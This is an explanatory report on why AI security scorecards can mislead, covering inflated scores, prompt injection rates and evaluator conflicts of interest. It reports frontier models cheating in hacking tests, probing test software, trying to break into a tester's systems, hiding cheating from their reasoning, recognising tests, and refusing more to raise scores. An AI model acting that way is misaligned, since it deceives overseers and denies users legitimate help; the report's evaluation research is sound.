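The best evidence for a scorecard would be that high-scoring models have fewer incidents in use. F5 cites an outside jailbreak study as support, but this only compares one test with another. Conley and Chang call their work a snapshot, with no follow-up. Researchers have compared crash-test ratings with records of real crashes, and a similar study of AI models would need three kinds of data.

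A study of whether high-scoring models are safer in use would first need a consistent count of incidents. Relying on public reports would penalise the developers that look hardest and disclose most. Developers can also miss incidents in their own searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four break-ins, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Independent reviewers could instead examine a random sample of each model's work, using the same definition of an incident.

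The second requirement is a measure of exposure, meaning how many tasks each model did. A model with 30 incidents in 10 million tasks has a better record than one with 10 incidents in 1 million. Developers and cloud companies have the task counts, so the study would need their cooperation.

Finally, the researchers would have to allow for differences in use. Banks might choose high-scoring models and also attract more attackers, which would make those models look less safe than the ones running recipe websites. A standard way to handle this is to fit an equation such as:

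log(expected incidents) = log(tasks) + a + b × score + controls

The controls would include the industry, the tools and data the model can access, and the guardrails around it. A negative b would mean that higher scores go with fewer incidents. If b were −0.05, a model that scored ten points higher would have about 39% fewer incidents in otherwise similar use.

Serious incidents may be too rare to use for comparing models. For a good chance of detecting that one model has half the incident rate of another, a study would need about 46 incidents from the worse model and 23 from the better one. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, mostly by looking for signs of internet access, and the search confirmed the same four break-ins. At four per 9.2 million, finding 46 break-ins would take more than 100 million flagged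 transcripts from the worse model alone. To make a study practical, researchers would have to count smaller, more common failures, such as an agent sending a customer's details to the wrong person, and assume that these predict the serious ones.

A company that already uses two models could avoid many of these problems by assigning customers to them at random. Both models would then face the same mix of requests and attackers, with the same tools and guardrails. The results would show which model was safer in that company's product. Results from many companies would show whether the higher-scoring model was usually safer.

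## How can a score rise without the model becoming safer?

A developer can enter several versions of a model and keep the best result, prepare for attacks it expects, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request), or make the model refuse more. It can also quote only its favourable scores. Models can also distort results by recognising a test or cheating on it. Most of the firm evidence comes from capability leaderboards, but the clearest case on security scorecards involves changes to the system prompt of xAI's Grok models.

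### Choosing the best of several tests

Suppose a model's true quality is 70, and each test reads 60 or 80 with equal chance. A developer that takes two tests and keeps the better one gets 60 only if both read 60, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore:

¼ × 60 + ¾ × 80 = 75

With three tests the average is 77.5, and with N tests it is 80 − 20 ÷ 2ᴺ. The model is the same throughout.

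Luck adds less on a large test. If errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten results exceeds the true value by about three quarters of the 95% margin of error. GPT-5.4's combined score on Cisco's leaderboard has a margin of about two points, so the best of ten would be about 1.5 points too high. That could still lift a model from 84, which Cisco rates Good, to Excellent. A developer gains more if the versions it tests really differ.

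This has happened on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by general quality. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model there and publish only one score. It counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Including the separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43.

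The researchers then tried it themselves. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response*. It said that any developer could test several versions, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Arena estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are much larger, but they are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

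If the published margins are the usual 95% ones, the difference between the identical copies has a margin of about 30 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be noise. But a developer that keeps the better copy benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the two different versions slightly exceeds its margin of 34, so some of it was probably real. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best version, which is true provided that customers get that version.

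There is reason to doubt that Llama 4's benchmark results all came from one model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, developers may still test several versions and see the results privately. But if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, so a retest in the example above would bring the expected score back to 70, but they leave any advantage that comes from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters.

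Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every submitted result permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Publishing everything would expose unreleased products, and some developers might stop submitting them. It also wouldn't reveal that a developer had run a public test many times on its own computers.

This route is only a possibility on security scorecards. Their publishers mostly pick released models and run the tests themselves. Gray Swan's contests are the most similar to Chatbot Arena, because the models stay anonymous while people attack them.

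### Preparing for known attacks

Leaked test questions are a well-documented problem on capability benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% of some question-answering benchmarks in material a model could have trained on. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answer options from a popular multiple-choice test 57% of the time, far more often than chance.

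A developer can also train a model on questions similar to those in a test without having the exact ones. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI, so the experiment can't show that the same training would raise a model's score in live voting.

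The evidence from security scorecards is weaker, since F5 had no direct proof for its suspicion that developers were "teaching to the test".

Filters can produce the same effect faster than training can. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes how Grok 4 answered a direct request about making a chemical weapon even after xAI had announced new safeguards. About a week later it refused, and the blogger's quick checks suggested that xAI was now blocking certain words. A word filter would raise a model's score on a fixed list of prompts but do little to stop an attacker who rephrased them. There is no sign that xAI made the change to improve a scorecard result.

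The obvious defence is to use new attacks and private test items. Wohnig and colleagues want something like a supervised exam, with secret questions, a sealed testing environment, and a fixed share of questions retired and published each round. They admit that writing good secret questions and running the exam would take a lot of work. A sealed test would also require developers to hand over their closed models, which most would probably refuse to do. Secrecy doesn't guarantee a useful score either, since private items widened the gap between scores and satisfaction on a few benchmarks in Dave and colleagues' simulation.

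Publishers could also measure the problem by testing each model on both old, public attacks and new ones of similar difficulty. Suppose older open-weight models do equally well on both sets, but a new model scores 95 on the old attacks and 80 on the new ones. Then its developer has probably prepared for the old set. The publisher would need to replace the new attacks once they became known.

### Changing the system prompt

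F5 named a rewritten system prompt as one possible reason for Grok 4.20's big improvement on Grok 3. That comparison skips Grok 4, whose scores are more revealing:

| F5 leaderboard | Model | CASI score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 3.32 |
| October 2025 | Grok 4 | 76.06 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 89.61 |
| June 2026 | Grok 4.20, reasoning off | 51.95 |
| June 2026 | Grok 4.20, reasoning on | 9.18 |

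Grok 4's score rose 73 points in about two months, although F5 Labs labelled the model it tested in October "0709", which matches the 9 July launch date. Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 fell from 77.62 to 76.29 over the same period, so an easier test can't explain Grok 4's gain.

In between, xAI had changed the safeguards around the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, describes a system prompt that tells Grok 4 which requests to refuse and warns it about jailbreaks. xAI found that putting the refusal policy in the prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers. It also filtered incoming requests. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a safety-related "fixed system prompt prefix" that xAI attached for business customers too.

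A prompt alone could have produced a jump of that size. For *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), the security vendor SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4. The model scored 0.3% for security with no system prompt and 90.74% with a basic one. SplxAI sells a tool that strengthens prompts, so it had an interest in finding that prompts matter, but the tool raised the score by only another three points.

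xAI's customers were better protected as long as the prompt stayed in place, so it would be unfair to call the higher score fake. But xAI could rewrite or remove the prompt at any time without renaming the model. The score described xAI's service on the day of the test, and a buyer could easily have read it as a property of Grok 4.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) credits training for the model's refusals, including practice in reasoning about the refusal policy, and doesn't mention a fixed safety prompt. So the model itself may well have improved at refusing. But in xAI's own tests, prompt injections succeeded against it 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 1% to 5% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributes this to the model following system prompts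 more closely.

The injection figures are only roughly comparable, because Grok 4 had its protective prompt during that test. Even so, a buyer who saw Grok 4.20 score 89.61 would not have guessed that it might be much easier to hijack than its predecessors. By June, its score had fallen to 9.18. New attacks probably account for part of the fall, since the unchanged Qwen3.5-397B lost 15 points in a month at that time, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

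Publishers could ask developers to disclose the prompts they add, as xAI already does for its consumer products, but only the developer of a closed model can confirm that the list is complete. Publishers could instead test each model with several system prompts like the ones buyers write, and report the range of scores. Using three prompts instead of one would triple the cost of testing. Arena's April policy, by contrast, let developers choose a system prompt for testing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, does not include that provision.

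A developer could also recognise a publisher's account and give it a safer version of the model than other customers get. No such case is known on an AI scorecard, but the antivirus company Qihoo 360 gave testers a version of its product with different settings from its customers' version. Publishers can guard against this by buying access anonymously, but thousands of attack prompts from a new account look suspicious, and the developer may suspend it. Developers also reserve some models for customers whose identity they have checked, so publishers can't test those anonymously.

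### Refusing more

A model can raise its score by becoming less useful if the scorecard counts only resistance to attack. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.3 on Cisco's formula, meaning its average attack success rate was 45.7%. If it refused 67% of all requests at random, including those from honest users, that rate would fall to about 15% and its score would rise to 85, which is rated Excellent.

No developer would release such a model, but one could make its model refuse slightly more often before a test. This could raise its score on any scorecard that doesn't include harmless requests, though nobody has shown a developer doing it on purpose. Developers' own reports can hide the same trade-off. xAI says it trained Grok 4.20 on both kinds of request to avoid needless refusals, but its results tables show only how often the model complied with harmful ones. Anthropic has reported tests of harmful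 and harmless requests side by side.

Adding harmless requests is a fairly easy remedy, but useful ones are hard to write. Nearly every model will answer a question about baking bread. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is a better test, but reviewers may disagree about how much detail a good answer should give. Developers can train on these questions too, so publishers need to replace them as often as they replace attacks.

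### Quoting the best result

With enough scorecards, almost any good model can come first somewhere. If ten equally secure models appeared on six independent scorecards, each model's chance of topping at least one would be:

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

A developer could truthfully report only the scorecard that gave it the best score. Companies that issue bonds have long had a similar choice among credit ratings.

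Developers pick out favourable security results, though the clearest examples are accurate but incomplete. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry", based on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Gemini 3 Pro did worse, at 92% with 100 attempts, and Anthropic published the full chart. But a reader who remembered only Anthropic's sentence would not know that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 usually succeeded when the attacker had 100 attempts.

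A later Anthropic result depends on the product around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero, but only with Auto Mode, a feature that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. A company that builds its own product on Opus 5 can't assume it will get the same result.

Developers also choose which tests to report. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection success rates from 0% to 78.6% for different uses of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3. A developer that publishes less can look safer because readers see fewer bad results.

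The press can make the same mistake. In March 2025, Fortune called Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most secure model yet, based on one audit. Less than eight weeks later, CalypsoAI scored it at 88.11, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 94.88, and cited the two scores as a warning to test before upgrading. Resellers also have a reason to quote security scorecards selectively, but there is no documented case of one doing so.

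A publisher could let companies quote its scores only with the date, the settings and a link to the full table. This rule would cost almost nothing, but it couldn't make a developer mention a bad result from another publisher. A shared register of every published score for each model would include those results, but someone would have to pay to maintain it.

### Recognising a test, or cheating in it

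If a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, then:

measured misconduct rate = true rate × (1 − a)

In 9% of xAI's simulated scenarios, Grok 4.20 said it was being tested. xAI warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, so 9% is a minimum. If the model recognised 9% of tests and always behaved safely in them, a true rate of unsafe behaviour of 10% would be measured as 9.1%, a small difference. If it recognised 60% of tests, the same rate would be measured as 4%.

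Some tests are easy for a model to recognise. xAI measures honesty with an adapted version of MASK, a public set of questions. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A capable model could guess that the tourist is not real.

Developers have documented this kind of awareness in their own safety tests, including the ones whose results Anthropic left out for Claude Haiku 4.5. It is less of a worry for jailbreak scorecards, because a model that treats every suspicious request as a possible test will refuse real attackers too. The risk is greater for tests of everyday conduct, where a model might be honest only when it detects signs of a test.

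Cheating is better documented, but the evidence comes from tests of capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked five frontier models, the most advanced available, to find hidden strings of characters by hacking into simulated computer systems. Its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that all five sometimes tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that the rules put off limits, or probing the test software for the answer. AISI ran 475 tests per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of them, or about 67.

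In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Successful cheating in these tests would have made the models look better at hacking, not safer. A model could in principle also cheat on a security scorecard, for example by finding the judge's instructions and writing replies to satisfy them, but AISI's study doesn't show that any model has.

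Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff also read the records before it publishes a capability result. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures. These checks delay results, and AISI expects cheating to become harder to spot as models improve. A scorecard publisher that sends each model 10,000 prompts could have people read only a sample of the replies. If they read 200 and found no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

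## Who pays the publishers, and does it bias the scores?

Publishers can distort scores too. They choose the models, settings, attacks and judge, and some make money from the results. A publisher may sell security products, work with developers, design its tests with industry partners or depend on donations, and each of these ties could bias the scores in a different way. The published results show little sign that publishers favour particular developers, but most publishers disclose too little about their income for outsiders to test this properly.

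### Publishers that sell security

F5, Cisco and the three companies that run RiskRubric with the Cloud Security Alliance all sell AI security. F5's article introducing its leaderboard ends with a sales pitch for F5 AI Red Team, through which F5 offers to apply "the same agentic red-teaming we use to evaluate base models" to a customer's own systems. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

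A security vendor gains if every model looks unsafe, because buyers who trust a model's own defences have less reason to pay for extra protection. Any resulting bias would lower every score but might not change the ranking, since the vendor has no obvious reason to favour one developer. It would harm buyers deciding whether to pay for a guardrail more than buyers choosing between two models.

The vendors' scores aren't especially low, though. All ten models in F5's August CASI table scored at least 89 out of 100. Cisco's rating bands are generous too, with milder labels than a company trying to frighten its customers would have chosen. Vendors also have a reason to rate some models well, because a leaderboard on which every model failed wouldn't help anyone choose a model.

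The vendors' commentary fits the prediction better. F5 blamed the Qwen models for a drop that probably came from its own new attacks, and Cisco stressed a gap between single-turn and multi-turn results that may partly come from how it counts attacks. A buyer who believes either account will want to pay for more tests. These could be ordinary mistakes, since F5 was just as quick to credit GPT-5.5 with a dramatic improvement, which doesn't help it sell guardrails. Still, a buyer should trust the vendors' numbers more than their explanations.

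### Publishers that work with developers

A tester paid by developers benefits when they look good, because unhappy clients can go elsewhere. Gray Swan has close links with developers. Several took part in its joint study with CAISI, and Anthropic has used a Gray Swan benchmark to promote a model. In its changelog for 2 December 2026, Gray Swan also mentions a "Meta credit" on the benchmark for cheating by agents, which suggests that Meta contributed to it. The tracker links to an independence policy, which would be useful to buyers only if it named the developers that pay Gray Swan and disclosed whether they see results before publication.

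The same changelog entry lists results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Cygnet is a Gray Swan product, so this is apparently a version of NVIDIA's model that Gray Swan has protected. In the November contest, a model listed only as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break. A company that sells protection for a model benefits if the unprotected version does badly and the protected one does well.

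Gray Swan would have found it hard to rig the contest, because members of the public wrote the attacks without knowing which model they faced. It has more control over its private benchmarks. Readers can at least see from the label whose product they are looking at. An outside tester could evaluate Cygnet, or Gray Swan could list its own products on a separate page.

Cisco ranks Anthropic's models against their competitors, but it also needs Anthropic's cooperation for one of its own products. According to Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026), Cisco announced on 10 November that it planned to add Anthropic's Claude Mythos to AI Defense, its product for securing AI systems. Cisco's tools will use Mythos to attack customers' models and applications, but customers won't get direct access to it.

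Cisco's report on 15 closed models came out six months before that announcement, so it is a useful baseline. If Claude models now rose on Cisco's leaderboard but not on others, the partnership would be one possible explanation. Using Mythos in the leaderboard tests could also bias the scores, because Mythos might be unusually good or bad at attacking other Claude models, which have probably had similar training. Cisco has announced no plan to do this.

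### When a developer buys the tester

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI models and agents to find weaknesses, and that it planned to build the technology into its platform for business agents. The companies did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and had a reported valuation of $86 million after a July 2025 funding round. By November, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

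Promptfoo is a tool that companies run themselves, so its results are not a scorecard. But a company that uses it to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's now relies on a test that OpenAI controls. OpenAI could, for example, be slow to add attacks that work well on its own models. Nobody has shown that it does this, and outsiders can check because Promptfoo's code is still open source, whereas they can't check F5's prompts.

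The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a company that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities. A developer with a large security business would gain if its own models looked safer than its competitors', which would be a worse conflict of interest than F5's or Cisco's.

Security companies are also buying testers. F5 bought CalypsoAI, and Agent Security Index lists SPLX, which measured how much a system prompt improved Grok 4, under the security company Zscaler. Each purchase leaves customers with one fewer tester that sells only testing.

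### Tests designed with industry partners

A benchmarking firm can report every result honestly and still favour its partners through its choice of tests. Artificial Analysis drew up its list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Its other supporters include security vendors such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, and model developers such as AI21 and NAVER. Another supporter, Scale AI, wrote the original version of one of the index's five evaluations. Artificial Analysis says the first version of the index covers the harms that industry partners identified as most concerning.

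The list covers deception, flattery, manipulative design and bias, but the index doesn't test them yet. The omission helps developers because some of their weaker results are in these areas, such as Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate for manipulative design on Gray Swan's tracker. Leaving out matters of judgment is still reasonable for a first version, because it is much easier to agree that a model shouldn't help with a nerve agent than to agree on when politeness becomes flattery. The index also leaves malicious tool calls for later, probably because tests of agents are harder to build.

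The rule that open-weight models get no filters works against NVIDIA, a lead partner whose Nemotron-3 Ultra is open-weight. If NVIDIA had been able to choose the rules, it would probably have asked for the same treatment as closed models.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a separate index of how well models find and fix software vulnerabilities. It said that NVIDIA also advised on the scope and methodology of this index, as did IBM, another model developer. The software companies Collinear AI and Vercel each contributed a private set of test items. This division is sensible, because a model developer that supplied test items could train its own model on them.

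### Donations from developers' staff

Of the six publishers compared earlier, FAR.AI and the Cloud Security Alliance are nonprofits. A nonprofit that depends on donations has no product to promote, but its donors may own part of a company that it tests. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems but doesn't publish one of these scorecards, gives unusually detailed figures for its funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations with no conditions attached. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had not carried out any paid evaluations.

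The 38% may understate the problem, because the policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave. It would leave out a founder who had left the developer but kept a large shareholding, or an outside investor. The policy also doesn't give the number of donors. A single donor who provides 32% of an organisation's income could cause a crisis by leaving, and so has much more power than 50 donors who provide the same amount between them.

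To guard against bias, Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, holds no shares in developers, and removes staff from evaluations of any company in which they have a significant financial interest. It also says it will disclose with each evaluation whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given it money.

METR, another nonprofit evaluator, is stricter about donations. It refuses money from employees of leading AI developers and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but the companies do give it significant free access to their models. A developer could withdraw that access, so METR is not completely independent of the companies either.

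### Looking for bias in the results

| Source of money | Example | Predicted bias | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security products | F5, Cisco | All models look unsafe | Lower scores than a publisher with nothing to sell gets from the same test |
| Work with developers | Gray Swan | Clients look good | Clients do better here than on other scorecards |
| Industry partners | Artificial Analysis | Tests suit the partners | Partners' models do better on the chosen tests than on those left out |
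| Donations | Transluce | Donors' employers look good | Milder findings about those companies than other evaluators report |

Suppose a publisher gives a client's model 90 and another developer's model 80, a gap of 10 points. Other publishers, after conversion to the same scale, give the two models 84 and 82, a gap of 2. The client has an unexplained advantage of 8 points. One pair proves nothing, because publishers use different attacks. If ordinary differences between tests made this figure vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average advantage of 8 points would be statistically significant only with at least 14 independent pairs:

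1.96 × 15 ÷ √14 = 7.9

An outsider would need to know who the clients are to do this, and the scorecards don't list them next to the scores.

Even without a client list, there is some evidence on whether Cisco favoured Anthropic. Among the seven models that both companies scored in or shortly before May 2026, Claude models ranked lower on Cisco's multi-turn test than on F5's, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. F5 put the four Claude models in the top four places, while Cisco put two OpenAI models ahead of all of them. Cisco's gaps were small enough to be due to chance, and the Mythos announcement came later, but the scores show no sign of favouritism.

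Both companies sell security, so they should have the same bias, yet their rankings of those seven models have little in common. Different methods and chance must explain most of the disagreement. Their financial interest would need to have a large effect on the scores to be detectable despite those differences.

Publishers with different interests agree more at the extremes. Claude models did very well on tests by the security vendors F5 and Cisco and by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Bias could explain this only if all three publishers favoured Anthropic. If each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly favouring a company, the chance that all three did would be only 0.8% (0.2³). But if one cause affected all three, such as a partnership or a shared group of donors, the chance would still be 20%. Agreement is therefore much better evidence when publishers disclose who funds them.

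A publisher could bias a scorecard without falsifying anything. Grok 4.1 Fast does far better on Cisco's tests with reasoning on, so a publisher could help or hurt xAI by choosing which setting to put first, though Cisco reported both. The small simulation in which developers paid their evaluator couldn't isolate the effect of payment, and credit ratings offer far better evidence on that question.

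### What AEF-1 requires

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Dave and colleagues list other founding members, including METR, the research institute RAND and a Princeton University group that runs a leaderboard of AI agents. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

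Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the working conditions that AEF-1 sets. The evaluator needs:

- **Access:** at least the freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings.
- **Resources:** enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Control of the work:** the final say over the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

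AEF-1 also requires that the developer of a system have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One item on a checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

AEF-1 is voluntary for evaluators and does not bind any commercial scorecard. None of its founding members is a security vendor, and F5's launch article doesn't mention AEF-1.

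Following it would also do little about a vendor's main conflict. No AI developer is known to control F5, so F5 could probably meet the rule on control and still earn more when models look unsafe. The general duty to disclose conflicts would probably require F5 to mention its products beside the scores. F5 already does this, but to sell the products rather than to warn readers about the conflict.

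The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed stricter rules for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. Its open letter from September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, says that leading developers should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. If the same rules applied to scorecards, Cisco's use of Mythos might break the rule against other significant business, and so might selling testing services to the developers on the leaderboard.

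### Bak-Coleman's objections

The sharpest criticism of the forum comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who is also sceptical of its members' wider concerns and calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three kinds of organisation. He asks how readers would feel if oil companies had the same links to the groups that assessed them.

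People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second article on 3 December 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps:

- **Recent employment.** The checklist asks only about current jobs, so it misses an evaluator who has just left a developer, recently worked for it as a consultant or is hoping for a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.
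- **Control by a rival.** AEF-1 bars control by the developer of the system but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, which might want a bad result. It does require disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may soften a report for fear that the developer won't invite it back.
- **Donors' stakes.** An evaluator's donors can own undisclosed shares in AI companies.

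He gives real examples of the first two. One evaluator in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research company Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and OpenAI's rules for the project cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

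AEF-1 does have a gap on recent employment, and a time limit would be easy to add. The gap is not as serious as it seems, because AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would arguably cover a job offer too. METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, even though the checklist didn't require it. But the general duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, which a specific question would avoid.

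Evaluators' need for future access to models is a harder problem because disclosure can't remove it. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. They found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access needed to run them never became more than partly independent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much power a developer can have without paying anything. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say what kind of evidence was missing.

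A scorecard publisher that tests released models through the developer's ordinary paid service doesn't need the developer to invite it or approve its report. It can lose access only if the developer suspends its account or reserves a model for selected customers.

Bak-Coleman shows that the links exist, but not that they changed any finding. He would say that the links matter anyway, because the public must be able to trust an evaluator, and that trust must be deserved. METR's own policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The only response he reports came after his first article.

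### Changing the rules, or who pays

Some of the people behind AEF-1 had already helped to propose stronger rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a plan in January for inspections of AI companies by outside auditors with access to confidential material. The first author of AEF-1, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, is among the contributors, though they don't all necessarily endorse every proposal. The plan would change four things:

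- **Disclosure** of financial relationships would be mandatory.
- **Cooling-off periods** would apply to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. This would close Bak-Coleman's gap on recent employment.
- **Standard contract terms** would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.
- **A supervisory body** would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The model is the US board that supervises the accountants who audit public companies.

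Disclosure and cooling-off periods would suit scorecards well, as would a supervisory body that could check a sample of the judge's decisions. Standard contracts would matter less, because developers don't usually choose who tests their released models.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start, so no tester would depend on a single developer. But the forum belongs to the developers, and a fund it ran might still favor testers who are lenient toward developers in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and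 fund evaluators, which would make them more independent of developers.

Neither proposal would change the incentives of F5 or Cisco, whose leaderboards help promote products they already sell. Disclosure is more practical for them. Next to each developer's scores, a publisher could list any payments, free access, investments or product partnerships involving that developer over the previous four years. Cisco's list would include Mythos. An outsider with enough of these lists could identify the pairs needed to test whether publishers favour the companies they do business with.

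## What do credit ratings show about who pays?

When bond issuers began paying for their own credit ratings around 1970, ratings rose slightly. The disastrous ratings came more than thirty years later, when issuers could shop among raters, the products had become hard to assess, and regulations gave buyers their own reason to want high ratings. AI developers mostly don't pay for their scores, so the best-known conflict of interest is weak for now, but some of the other conditions already exist for AI scorecards.

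### From charging investors to charging issuers

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its rating is an opinion about how likely the borrower, or issuer, is to repay it. Grades run from AAA down to D, which means the issuer has defaulted. Bonds rated BBB and above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk". Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that investors want accurate ratings but issuers want high ones, because a better grade lets them borrow more cheaply.

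John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors. According to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on US government archives, his company had no more than four staff between 1920 and 1935. Rating agencies began charging bond issuers in stages from 1968. Cato Institute (2002) gives two likely reasons. Cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying for them, and the bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 made investors so nervous that issuers would pay for a good grade. AI scorecards have the same copying problem, since readers can get them free online.

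The new fees paid for far more research. By 1995, S&P employed 800 analysts and Moody's 560. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, a rating for a $500 million bond would have cost $212,500.

### What happened when S&P switched

S&P started charging companies for bond ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged companies, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A stronger economy can't explain why the gap closed, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

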